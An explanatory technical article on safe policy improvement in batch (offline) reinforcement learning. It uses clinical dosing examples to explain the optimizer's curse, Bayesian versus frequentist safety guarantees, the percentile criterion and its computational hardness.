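# Safe policy improvement in batch reinforcement learning: the high-probability guarantee and why it is hard to optimise

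## What is the problem of improving a policy from logged data alone?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. It produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation that can arise. Most such algorithms learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where a bad decision wastes only computing time. In batch reinforcement learning, which many authors now call offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm instead receives a fixed log of past decisions and their results and must return a policy without trying it out. Safe policy improvement also requires that the new policy be, with high probability, no worse than the baseline policy, which is the one already in use.

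The dosing of insulin in diabetes is a useful case. Brunskill (2018), in *Lecture 12*, of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, gives a rule for the size of an injection:

injection = (blood glucose − target blood glucose) / CF + meal size / CR

CF and CR are constants that a doctor sets for the patient, so choosing a policy here means choosing two numbers. Suppose a clinic has ten years of records from patients on its present settings and wants better ones. Too much insulin can bring blood sugar dangerously low within hours, while slightly high blood sugar causes damage that builds up over years. The clinic cannot responsibly try settings at random, and if it adopts bad ones, it may not find out for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) raises the same concern about clinical tests and crop management, where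 it can take several years to assess a treatment's outcome.

A simulator could help, but Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that accurate ones are hard to build for applications such as adaptive clinical trials and online education, because they would have to imitate patients and students. The clinic also can't test a new policy on held-out records the way an engineer tests an image classifier on held-out photographs. Each photograph comes with the right answer, but a patient record shows only what followed the dose the patient received. It gives no direct evidence about what would have happened if the new policy had chosen a different dose.

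### Environment, return and estimated model

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, here called the environment:

M = (S, A, P, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. In the clinic, a state might be the current glucose reading and the size of the coming meal, and an action is a dose. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the patient is in state s and receives action a. R(s, a) is the reward for that step, for instance 1 if the next reading is in the healthy range and 0 otherwise. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

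A policy is a function π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. Its return in the environment M is the expected discounted sum of the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on that it collects:

ρ(π, M) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. Laroche and colleagues use γ = 0.95 in their tests on small environments. At that value, a reward 20 steps ahead keeps about 36% of its weight, and the return can't exceed 20 times the largest single reward, because the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20. A clinic that cares about complications a thousand doses away needs a γ much closer to 1. Those complications would keep about 37% of their weight at γ = 0.999 but almost none at 0.95.

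The algorithm does not have P or R. It has the log, and from the log it can count. N(s, a) is the number of times that the log shows action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those occasions on which s′ came next. One action in one state is a state-action pair, and these pairs are the unit in which the evidence accumulates. The natural estimate of a transition probability is the observed frequency:

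P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

These frequencies and the average observed rewards form the estimated model M̂. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that M̂ is a point estimate and does not account for uncertainty. One recovery in one trial and a thousand recoveries in a thousand trials both give P̂ = 1. For a state-action pair that never occurs in the log, the formula divides zero by zero, so the programmer has to define the estimate by some convention.

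The simplest method of batch learning treats M̂ as if it were the real environment and computes the policy with the highest return in it. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. It takes little computation and would find the best policy if the log held unlimited data on every state-action pair, but real logs hold limited data.

### Why the best policy in the estimated model is often a bad one

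Suppose a clinic's standard treatment succeeds with probability 0.6, and the log contains enough cases of it to estimate this rate almost exactly. The log also contains one case of each of ten alternatives, which each succeed with probability 0.4. An alternative that succeeded in its only trial has an estimated success rate of 1. The probability that at least one did is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.994. A greedy learner, which picks the action with the highest estimate, would then switch to such an alternative. The clinic's success rate would drop from 60% to 40%, while the model estimated from the log would predict 100%.

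Each of the ten estimates is unbiased, since it would average 0.4 over many repetitions of the log. Bias enters when the learner picks the highest estimate, because this favours estimates that are high by chance. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. More data reduces it. With ten trials of each alternative, the chance that at least one shows seven or more successes is still about 43%, but with a hundred trials each, the chance that any shows more than sixty is far below one in a thousand. However, a log produced by the baseline policy is unlikely to contain a hundred trials of actions which that policy hardly ever takes.

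Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give an extreme version of this example. Their environment has one state and 1,000 actions. The first action succeeds with probability 0.99 and has 10,000 trials in the log. Each of the others succeeds with probability 0.01 and has one trial. A person looking at the data would easily pick the first action. But its 10,000 trials will almost certainly include a failure, which puts its estimated success rate slightly below 1. At least one of the 999 bad actions will almost certainly have succeeded in its only trial, which gives it an estimate of exactly 1. The greedy learner picks the action with the highest estimate, so it almost never picks the good one.

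Buckman and colleagues also prove a general bound that explains the pattern, and a simple version of it takes one line. Let π* be the best policy in the true environment M and π̂ the best policy in the estimated model M̂. Then

ρ(π*, M) − ρ(π̂, M) ≤ [ρ(π*, M) − ρ(π*, M̂)] + [ρ(π̂, M̂) − ρ(π̂, M)]

The inequality holds because π̂ scores at least as well as π* in M̂. The first bracket measures how far the model underestimates one good policy, and it is small when the log has plenty of data on good behaviour. The second bracket measures how far the model overestimates the chosen policy, π̂. Since nobody can tell in advance which policy that will be, this bracket is sure to be small only if the model doesn't badly overestimate any policy in the set. Overestimates are therefore much more dangerous than underestimates. A bad policy is chosen if its estimate is the highest, but underestimating a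 good policy does harm only if no other good policy has a fair estimate.

Buckman and colleagues defend the example of a thousand actions in one state by comparing it to choosing a policy in an environment with many states, where the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. An environment with 25 states and 4 actions, the size of a small test problem, has 4²⁵ deterministic policies, about 10¹⁵. They add that bad policies vastly outnumber good ones in most real tasks, so a policy chosen by luck will probably be bad. They defend this assumption about real tasks as plausible but do not prove it.

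Having many states also makes matters worse in a way that the one-state examples hide. The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Suppose that the log shows some action once, in a patient who then recovered, when the true probability of recovery is 0.1. The estimated model M̂ gives that action a recovery probability of 1, so its estimated value is far too high. Through the equation above, the error passes, slightly discounted, to every state from which a policy can reach a state where the action is available. The optimal policy in M̂ will then choose actions several steps earlier that lead patients towards it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same mechanism for learning algorithms that estimate values directly, and traces the error to actions with little support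 in the data, whose values the algorithm has to extrapolate.

A long log does not guarantee safety either. In a grid of 25 states, Laroche and colleagues observed catastrophic policies from this method even with large logs. They attribute this to the baseline policy, which took some actions so rarely that a large log still held only one or two observations of them. A longer log adds observations of these rare state-action pairs, but it also introduces new pairs that have been observed only once.

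### From a single estimate to a distribution

The estimated model doesn't show whether a probability was estimated from one trial or a thousand, but a Bayesian approach keeps this information. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments that expresses what is plausible before anyone looks at the log. Conditioning on the log turns the prior into the posterior, the distribution over environments given the data. For transition probabilities, a convenient prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter αᵢ per possible outcome, and its density at (p₁, …, pₖ) is proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ^(αᵢ − 1). The expected probability of outcome i is αᵢ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and the larger that sum, the more tightly the distribution clusters around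 its mean. Adding each observed count to the matching parameter gives the posterior, which is also a Dirichlet distribution. In the simplest case, according to *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), the prior consists of an independent Dirichlet distribution for each state and action.

Russel and Petrik, in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, a poster from the University of New Hampshire, give a small worked example. From a state s₀ the process moves to one of three successors, worth 10, 5 and −1. The log shows 4 transitions to the first, 6 to the second and 1 to the third. The estimated model puts the value of s₀ at

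4/11 · 10 + 6/11 · 5 + 1/11 · (−1) = 6.27

The posterior on the poster is Dirichlet(5, 7, 2), which follows from the counts and a Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior, under which all probability lists are equally likely. Each draw from this posterior is one possible environment with its own value for s₀. The poster lists two draws, (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with values of 5.4 and 7.4. Many draws give a distribution of values with a mean of 5.93.

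A cautious user can ask for a value that the true one exceeds with a probability of, say, 80%. The poster calls this quantile of the distribution the lower 80% quantile and gives it as 5.8, which does not follow from the poster's own numbers. Under Dirichlet(5, 7, 2), the value of s₀ exceeds 5.8 with a probability of only about 57%, and the correct quantile is about 5.16. The poster also incorrectly gives the true value as 6.3, when the true probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 give 5.3.

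The log happened to contain few of the bad transitions, 1 in 11 when the true rate is 1 in 5, so the point estimate of 6.27 is nearly a full point above the action's true value of 5.3. Suppose the baseline policy takes a different action, worth 5.5. A learner that uses the point estimate or the posterior mean would switch to the worse action, while one that uses the lower quantile of 5.16 would stay with the baseline. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, the quantile would rise to about 6.2, close to the point estimate, and the learner that uses it would become less cautious without any change to its rule.

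The same calculation applies to the ten alternative treatments. With two outcomes and a Dirichlet(1, 1) prior, a single success gives a Dirichlet(2, 1) posterior. Its mean success rate is 2/3, still above 0.6, so averaging over the posterior does not prevent the bad switch. Using the lower 80% quantile does, because it is √0.2, or about 0.45. A better prior would also have prevented the switch. Under Dirichlet(4, 6), which has a mean success rate of 0.4, one success raises the mean only to 5/11. But the quantile does not reliably make up for a poor prior. If the log had held three trials of each alternative, three successes out of three would have raised the quantile under Dirichlet(1, 1) to about 0.67, which is above 0.6. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds in all three trials is about 48%. A user who is unsure of the prior therefore has good reason to require more than 80%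 confidence.

Whether a policy should be cautious depends on what one wants to maximise. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports that a greedy policy did better than one that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, averaged over many synthetic one-step decision problems drawn from the prior. This is consistent with theory, since the action with the highest posterior mean is by construction the best on average when the prior is right. A clinic, though, faces one environment, its prior may be wrong, and its patients bear the consequences if it is. In that situation, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* lists two advantages of a low quantile over the average: the resulting policy is less likely to fail catastrophically because of errors in the model, and the quantile is a lower bound on the true return that the user can act on. In *Beyond Confidence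 Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) explain that if the bound is low, the people responsible can collect more data, improve the model or keep the policy they have.

An algorithm for the clinic must also be able to reach that last decision. In Brunskill's words, it must guarantee, with a probability the user chooses, that it "will not change your policy to one that is worse than the current policy". She adds that this guarantee must not depend on how the algorithm's settings are tuned. Greedy optimisation of the estimated model cannot meet this requirement, because it returns the policy with the highest estimated value even when little data supports that estimate. A safe algorithm must be able to return the baseline policy unchanged, and it should do so when the log contains only one trial of each alternative treatment.

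## What does the high-probability guarantee promise, and what does it leave out?

Laroche and colleagues express the safety requirement as an optimisation problem with a constraint. The algorithm looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[ ρ(π, M) | data ]

subject to P( ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ | data ) ≥ 1 − δ

"Data" means the log, and M is a random environment that follows the posterior. The objective in the first line is the new policy's return, averaged over the posterior. The constraint in the second line compares the new policy with the baseline policy π_b in the same environment M. The new policy fails in M if its return is below the baseline's by more than the tolerance ζ, and the posterior probability of failure must be at most δ, for example 0.05.

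The baseline policy always satisfies this constraint. If π is π_b, the inequality holds in every environment for any ζ ≥ 0, so its probability is 1. An algorithm that ignored the log and always returned the baseline policy would therefore be safe, but it would never improve on the baseline. The objective ranks the policies that satisfy the constraint. Since the baseline is one of them, the chosen policy's mean return over the posterior is at least as high as the baseline's.

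Suppose that a clinic's log leaves three environments possible:

| Environment | Posterior probability | Baseline policy's return | New policy's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| B | 0.06 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| C | 0.04 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The new policy's mean gain is 0.90 · 2 − 0.06 · 1 − 0.04 · 1 = 1.7. With ζ = 0, however, it fails in B and C, which have a total probability of 0.10. This exceeds δ = 0.05, so a clinic choosing between only these two policies would keep the baseline and forgo the mean gain. With ζ = 1, the new policy doesn't fail in any of the three environments, so the clinic would adopt it. The clinic would also adopt the new policy with ζ = 0 if it raised δ to 0.10.

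The constraint limits the probability of a failure but not its size. If the new policy's return in environment C were −30 instead of 3, the policy would still satisfy the constraint at ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, because C has a probability of only 0.04. Its mean gain would drop to 0.38 but remain positive, so the clinic would adopt a policy with a 4% chance of losing 34 points. The size of that loss affects only the objective, where gains in other environments can offset it.

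How large a decline a given ζ permits depends on the discount factor γ. In the clinic, where each healthy reading earns a reward of 1, a policy that lowers the share of healthy readings by 5 percentage points at every step reduces the return by 0.05/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 this loss is 1, so a tolerance of ζ = 1 would permit that decline indefinitely. At γ = 0.999 the same tolerance permits a decline of only 0.1 percentage points.

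SPIBB, the method of Laroche and colleagues, copies the baseline policy on state-action pairs with few observations. According to *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025), its users often set δ and the threshold for "few", then compute the resulting ζ. Users should compare this ζ with the range of possible returns, because a tolerance as wide as that range would let any policy pass.

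### Bayesian and frequentist readings

The constraint above treats the log as fixed and the environment as random. Many theorems about safe policy improvement do the opposite. Petrik and Russell distinguish a Bayesian guarantee, which is conditional on the data, from a frequentist one, which is conditional on the environment:

Bayesian: P( the new policy fails | data ) ≤ δ, for the log at hand

Frequentist: P( the new policy fails | M ) ≤ δ, for every environment M

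The frequentist version takes the probability over logs. If one environment produced many logs and the algorithm learned a policy from each, at most a share δ of these policies would fail, apart from chance variation. This guarantee is a property of the algorithm and requires no prior. The Bayesian version is about the one policy that the algorithm learned from the one log that exists, and it depends on the prior. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) make a similar distinction in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. They define a safe algorithm by the probability that it returns a bad policy. They add that calling a single policy safe is "a statement about our belief" given the data.

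The two probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose patients recover with probability 0.6 on a hospital's standard treatment. On a new drug, they recover with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.4 if it doesn't. The log contains five patients who took the drug, and the hospital switches to it only if all five recovered. If the drug doesn't work, the hospital switches with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If the drug works, the rule can't fail, because switching raises the recovery rate and staying with the standard treatment leaves it unchanged. The rule's frequentist failure probability is therefore at most about 1% in either environment.

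Now suppose that only one in a hundred candidate drugs works, and that all five patients recovered. The posterior probability that the drug does not work is

0.99 · 0.4⁵ / (0.99 · 0.4⁵ + 0.01 · 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.76

The hospital will switch, which is probably a mistake. The frequentist guarantee still holds, because five recoveries occur in only about 1.3% of logs. In all the others, the hospital keeps its standard treatment and cannot fail. These logs also count towards the guarantee, so the failure rate can be low over all logs but high among those that lead to a switch.

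The general relation follows from the rules of probability. Let F(M, D) be 1 if the policy that the algorithm learns from log D fails in environment M, and 0 otherwise. A frequentist guarantee means that, for every M,

Σ_D P(D | M) F(M, D) ≤ δ

Averaging over any prior P(M) keeps the left side at or below δ. Since P(M) P(D | M) = P(D) P(M | D), the average can also be written with the sum over logs on the outside:

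Σ_D P(D) [ Σ_M P(M | D) F(M, D) ] ≤ δ

The expression in square brackets is the posterior failure probability after log D. A frequentist guarantee thus bounds this probability on average over logs, whatever the prior, but not for any particular log. The bound on the average still limits how often the probability can be high. At δ = 0.05, the chance of getting a log that puts the posterior failure probability above one half is at most 10%, because a larger chance would push the average above 0.05.

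Meeting the Bayesian constraint also doesn't guarantee meeting the frequentist one. An algorithm that meets the Bayesian constraint on every log has a frequentist failure probability of at most δ on average over environments drawn from the prior, but the probability may be much higher in one of them. If environment C has a prior probability of 0.04 and no log can distinguish it from A and B, the algorithm may fail in C every time and still meet the Bayesian constraint at δ = 0.05.

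Which version is more useful depends on who relies on it. If the frequentist guarantee holds at δ = 0.05, a company that installs the algorithm in a thousand hospitals can expect at most 50 of them to receive a failing policy, whatever their environments are like. A single hospital with one log would rather know the posterior probability that its own new policy fails, but that probability is only as reliable as the prior.

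Laroche and colleagues describe SPIBB's bounds as Bayesian, in contrast to the frequentist bounds of importance sampling, a method that estimates a new policy's return by reweighting the returns in the log. Their proof doesn't support this description. For its probabilistic step they refer to a proposition by Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*. That proposition rests on a concentration inequality, which limits how far observed frequencies are likely to stray from the true probabilities. For a state-action pair with N observations, it is

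P( ‖P̂(· | s, a) − P(· | s, a)‖₁ ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^|S| − 2) · exp(−N ε² / 2)

The distance on the left is the sum of the absolute errors over all possible next states, and |S| is the number of states. With two states, 100 observations and ε = 0.3, the right side is about 0.022. So if a hundred patients receive a treatment, the probability that the observed recovery rate is wrong by 0.15 or more is at most about 2.2%, whatever the true rate is. The true probabilities P are fixed here, with no prior over them, and the estimate P̂ is random because it depends on which patients happened to recover.

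Petrik and colleagues add up these error probabilities over all state-action pairs to get a set of environments around the estimated model that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability is over logs. SPIBB's guarantee is therefore frequentist too. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, state it for the one true environment, without a posterior. Petrik and Russell prove both kinds of guarantee separately. Their guarantee is conditional on the environment when they build the set of environments from a concentration inequality, and on the log when they build it from the posterior. The posterior version needs a prior and samples from the posterior, neither of which SPIBB uses.

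Laroche and colleagues thus pose a Bayesian problem and prove a frequentist theorem. The difference often matters little when every relevant state-action pair has many observations and the prior doesn't rule out the truth, because the posterior then clusters tightly around the estimated model. With few observations, it can matter as much as it did for the hospital's five patients. Recent papers don't always make clear which version they use. For example, the definition in Engelen and colleagues' paper requires a probability greater than 1 − δ but doesn't specify whether the log or the environment is random.

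Searching over many policies also affects the frequentist and Bayesian versions differently. Thomas and colleagues note that if an algorithm tests two policies on the same data, each with an error probability of δ, the probability of wrongly accepting at least one can reach 2δ. A frequentist method has to allow for this. SPIBB's proof does so by bounding the error of the estimated model, which simultaneously limits the error for every policy SPIBB may choose. The Bayesian version needs no correction if the prior is right, because the posterior is already conditioned on the whole log and a policy's failure probability under it does not depend on how many other policies the algorithm considered.

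Experiments usually measure the frequentist failure rate or its average over environments. In their grid test, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs from the same environment for each log size and trained a policy on each log. The share of bad policies therefore estimates the frequentist failure probability in that grid. In another test, they generated a new random environment for each repetition, which averages the failure rate over environments as well as logs. Neither test measures the probability of failure given one particular log.

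### Relative and absolute guarantees

Laroche and colleagues use a relative constraint, which compares two policies. An absolute guarantee compares the new policy's return with a fixed number. Thomas and colleagues let the user choose this number, ρ₋, and require that the probability of outputting a policy whose return is below ρ₋ be at most δ. If no candidate passes their test, the algorithm outputs "No Solution Found", and the user keeps the existing policy.

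The floor can also be a result of the optimisation. Laroche and colleagues took the name "percentile criterion" and the idea behind it from Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. The original version has no baseline policy:

maximise y over y and π, subject to P( ρ(π, M) ≥ y | data ) ≥ 1 − δ

For a given policy, the best y is a low quantile of its return over the posterior. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, likens the criterion to Value at Risk, which banks use to measure the loss they will exceed only with a small probability. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the two as equivalent under a mild continuity condition. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), a working paper from Imperial College London, gives a frequentist counterpart. Its method uses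 the log to find a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then computes the policy with the highest worst-case return in that region and uses that return as the floor.

A policy can meet an absolute guarantee and fail a relative one, or the reverse. In the three-environment example with δ = 0.05, the highest floor for the new policy is 9, because its return is at least 9 in A and B, which together have a probability of 0.96. The highest floor for the baseline is 10. A clinic that set ρ₋ = 9 would accept the new policy, even though that policy has a 10% chance of being worse than the baseline. Another policy has returns of 11, 11 and 5, one point higher than the baseline's in every environment, so it is certain to be an improvement. But a clinic that required a return of at least 9 with δ = 0.01 would reject it because its return is below 9 in C, as is the baseline's.

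An absolute floor makes sense when any policy has to meet a minimum standard. A relative guarantee sets no such minimum, so if the clinic's present policy is poor, an equally poor one satisfies the constraint. But a relative guarantee is not affected by problems that no policy could avoid. If patients are harder to treat than estimated from the log, the returns of both policies fall and the difference between them may stay the same.

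In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the floor to an estimate of the initial policy's return. They recommend this to users who want assurance that the algorithm will not make things worse, but that assurance is only as reliable as the estimate. If the initial policy's true return is 10 and the estimate is 9.5, a policy with a return of 9.6 meets the floor but is worse than the one it replaces.

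A stricter test would compare the lowest plausible return of the new policy with the highest plausible return of the baseline. Petrik and colleagues object that this is too conservative, because the two returns can come from different environments. The policy with returns of 11, 11 and 5 would fail this test over A, B and C, since its lowest return is 5 and the baseline's highest is 10. Even the baseline would fail against itself, since its lowest return is 4. Laroche and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same M on both sides of the inequality.

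A fixed floor has an advantage when the clinic updates its policy repeatedly. If each new policy becomes the baseline for the next update, a relative guarantee permits a loss of ζ every time. After ten updates, the return could be 10ζ below its starting point without any update having failed. With a floor fixed at the first policy's return, the permitted losses don't add up. The failure probabilities still add up in both cases. Thomas and colleagues note that their guarantee applies to each update separately. At δ = 0.05, the probability that at least one of ten updates fails can be as high as 50%, or would be about 40% if the failures were independent.

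### Chance within an episode

The return ρ(π, M) is an average over random transitions, so individual patients can do much better or worse than it, even when the environment is fully known. The probability in the constraint covers only uncertainty about which environment is the true one. Laroche and colleagues call this parametric uncertainty and distinguish it from internal uncertainty, the randomness that remains when the environment is known. Like Scholl and colleagues, they note that "safety" has several meanings in reinforcement learning and restrict their work to parametric uncertainty.

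As a result, a policy that is safe in this sense can have disastrous episodes. Suppose the baseline gives every patient a return of 10, while a new policy gives 99 patients in 100 a return of 12 and the remaining one −100. The new policy's mean is 10.88, so it passes at ζ = 0. More data would not change this, because with an unlimited log the posterior would narrow to the true environment, and the new policy would satisfy the constraint with certainty.

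The choice of reward can hide such risks. In the insulin example, a healthy reading earns 1 and any other reading earns 0, so a dangerously low reading earns the same as a slightly high one. If the baseline produces 30% slightly high readings and 0.1% dangerously low ones, its average reward per step is 0.699. A more aggressive policy that produces 20% slightly high readings and 2% dangerously low ones earns 0.78. It would pass the constraint although it makes dangerous lows twenty times as frequent. The clinic could give each dangerous low a reward of −5, which would lower the averages to 0.694 for the baseline and 0.68 for the aggressive policy. But this penalty still wouldn't limit how often dangerous lows occur. A policy that kept them at 2% and cut slightly high readings to 16% would earn 0.72 and pass again. To cap their frequency, the clinic has to add a separate constraint, such as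 a limit on their expected number or a shield that blocks certain actions.

The average also runs over patients who start in different states. If 90% of them gain 2 points under a new policy and 10% lose 5, the mean gain is 1.3 and the policy passes. SPIBB's bound is stronger than the criterion in this respect because, as Scholl and colleagues state it, the bound holds for every state. It therefore also limits the expected loss of a group of patients who start in a state that no other patients start in. It does not limit the expected loss of a group that differs from other patients in ways the state does not record.

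## Why is the criterion intractable for a general posterior, and which assumptions make it solvable?

The safety constraint asks how the return varies over the posterior, so the difficulty starts with how the return depends on the environment. For a policy π, let P_π be the matrix of its transition probabilities from state to state, r_π the vector of its expected rewards in each state, and p₀ the probabilities of the starting states. The equation for the value of a state then becomes V = r_π + γP_πV. Solving it for V and averaging over the starting states gives

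ρ(π, M) = p₀ᵀ (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π

The return is linear in the rewards, but it is a ratio of polynomials in the transition probabilities because it involves a matrix inverse. These polynomials can have degree as high as the number of states.

An example with one unknown probability shows the effect. Suppose a patient on a maintenance drug earns a reward of 1 at every healthy step, stays healthy with probability p, and earns nothing after a relapse, which is permanent. The return from the healthy state is 1/(1 − γp). The log contains eight steps on the drug and no relapse, so under a uniform prior the posterior is Dirichlet(9, 1), and the posterior mean of p is 0.9. With γ = 0.95, the return at p = 0.9 is about 6.9. The posterior mean of the return is much higher, about 9.2, because the return rises steeply towards 20 as p approaches 1. The 5% quantile of the return is about 3.1.

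That quantile is easy to find, because there is only one unknown and the return rises with it. With many unknown probabilities, the environments in which a policy fails form a region with a curved boundary. The failure probability is an integral over that region, which generally has no closed form.

### Checking a given policy

A computer can estimate this integral by sampling. It draws an environment from the posterior, computes the returns of the new policy and the baseline by solving a system of linear equations for each, and records a failure if the new policy's return is more than ζ below the baseline's. If the failure probability is 5% or more, the chance that 59 independent draws contain no failure is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A clinic that sees no failures in 59 draws can therefore reject a failure probability of 5% or more at 95% confidence.

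This test often rejects good policies. A policy with a 1% failure probability has a 45% chance of failing in at least one of the 59 draws. With 1,000 draws, the clinic can permit up to 38 failures at the same confidence, and that policy will almost certainly pass.

The search for a policy must not use the draws that later test it. A policy with a failure probability of 10% has only a 0.2% chance of passing all 59 draws. But if an algorithm tries 1,000 such policies on the same draws, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 86%. An estimate from a few draws therefore needs a correction for the search, which the exact posterior probability does not. Using a new set of draws for the test avoids this problem and requires only computing time, not more patients. However, a wrong prior cannot be detected from the draws, no matter how many there are.

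### Searching for the best policy

A policy search algorithm can also replace the posterior with a list of draws from it. The policy must then pass in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the draws, but the constraint doesn't specify which ones. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose which 5 of 100 draws may fail, and about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 of 1,000.

This freedom can make the set of safe policies non-convex, so that a mixture of two safe policies is unsafe. Suppose that three environments have posterior probabilities of 0.04, 0.04 and 0.92. Compared with the baseline, treatment A loses 3 points in the first environment, treatment B loses 3 points in the second, and each gains 1 point in the other two. At ζ = 0 and δ = 0.05 both treatments are safe, since each fails with a probability of 0.04. A policy that gives each treatment to half the patients loses 1 point in both the first and the second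 environment, so it fails with a probability of 0.08 and is unsafe.

The set of safe policies is therefore not convex, because a mixture of two safe policies can be unsafe. If B were slightly better than A, an algorithm that starts at A and improves its policy in small steps might never reach B. Every mixture that gives each treatment to more than a quarter of the patients is unsafe, and the safe route through the baseline requires giving up some of the gain first.

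Besides choosing the failing draws, one must find a policy that works in many environments at once. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, regard this second requirement as the main challenge, because it makes even the policy with the best average return hard to find. For example, a patient receives two courses of treatment and recovers only if both suit the illness. Drug a works in both courses in one environment, drug b works in both in the other, and the two environments are equally likely. Giving a twice or b twice cures the patient with probability 1/2, while giving one of each never does. The best second drug therefore depends on the first, even if the recorded state between the courses is always the same.

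In a single known environment, the best action in a state doesn't depend on earlier states and actions. Dynamic programming relies on this property to work backwards from later states to earlier ones, but the property fails when one policy has to serve several environments. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* restores a backward computation by taking a quantile at each state separately, but this optimises only a lower bound on the true quantile.

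### Hardness results for rewards and transitions

Delage and Mannor studied the version of the criterion without a baseline, which maximises a floor y. Their abstract calls some forms of uncertainty efficiently solvable and others "highly intractable". The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* restates the results:

| Uncertain quantity | Posterior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Gaussian | Efficiently solvable |
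| Rewards | General | NP-hard |
| Transitions | Dirichlet | Approximately solvable with enough data |
| Transitions | General | NP-hard |

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a large class of other problems, for which nobody has found one. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so many individual instances may still be easy.

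A puzzle about party invitations shows where the hardness comes from. A host wants to invite as many of m people as possible, but no two who dislike each other. This is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard. To turn it into a choice of policy, let each person be a state, with the actions "invite" and "leave out". An episode starts in a random state and ends after one action, so the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain. The posterior consists of equally likely environments of two kinds:

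- for each person, an environment that pays 1 for inviting that person and nothing else;
- for each hostile pair, an environment that pays 1 for leaving out either of the two.

The task is now to find a policy with a return of at least 1/m in as many environments as possible. A policy passes in a person's environment only if it is certain to invite that person. It passes in a pair's environment if the probabilities of inviting the two people add up to at most 1, and fails if it is certain to invite both.

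If there are E hostile pairs, a policy that invites a compatible group of k people passes in E + k environments. Inviting both members of a hostile pair can't achieve more passes than inviting the largest compatible group, because the policy fails in the environment of every such pair, and removing one person from each pair would gain at least as many passes as it lost. So if δ is set to require E + k passes, the best floor y reaches 1/m exactly when a compatible group of k people exists. A fast algorithm for the percentile criterion would therefore also solve the host's problem.

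The same construction works for uncertain transitions if the action leads to a state that gives the reward instead of giving it directly. But each of these environments ties the rewards of many states together. The usual Dirichlet posterior treats state-action pairs as independent, so the construction does not prove that case NP-hard.

With a relative constraint, the baseline is always safe, but to find the best safe policy the algorithm still has to choose the environments in which the policy may fail.

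### Known transitions and Gaussian rewards

The problem is tractable if the transition probabilities are known and the posterior over rewards is Gaussian. For example, a warehouse manager might know how stock moves but not what storage and shortages will cost.

The solution describes a policy by its discounted occupancies. The occupancy x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ. The occupancies of any policy are non-negative and satisfy a linear equation for each state s′:

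Σₐ x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

Conversely, any x that meets these conditions corresponds to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b). The return is xᵀr, where r is the vector of rewards, so changing variables from π to x removes the matrix inverse.

Let μ be the posterior mean of r, Σ its covariance matrix, and x_b the occupancies of the baseline, which are fixed numbers because the transitions are known. The difference in return, (x − x_b)ᵀr, is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables and therefore Gaussian itself. It exceeds −ζ with a probability of at least 1 − δ exactly when

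(x − x_b)ᵀμ − z √( (x − x_b)ᵀ Σ (x − x_b) ) ≥ −ζ

Here z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, about 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference. It behaves like the length of a vector, so its value for a mixture of two occupancy vectors is at most the weighted average of its values for the two. When δ is below 1/2, z is positive, so every mixture of two safe occupancy vectors is also safe, unlike the mixture of treatments A and B above. This argument fails for δ above 1/2, where z is negative.

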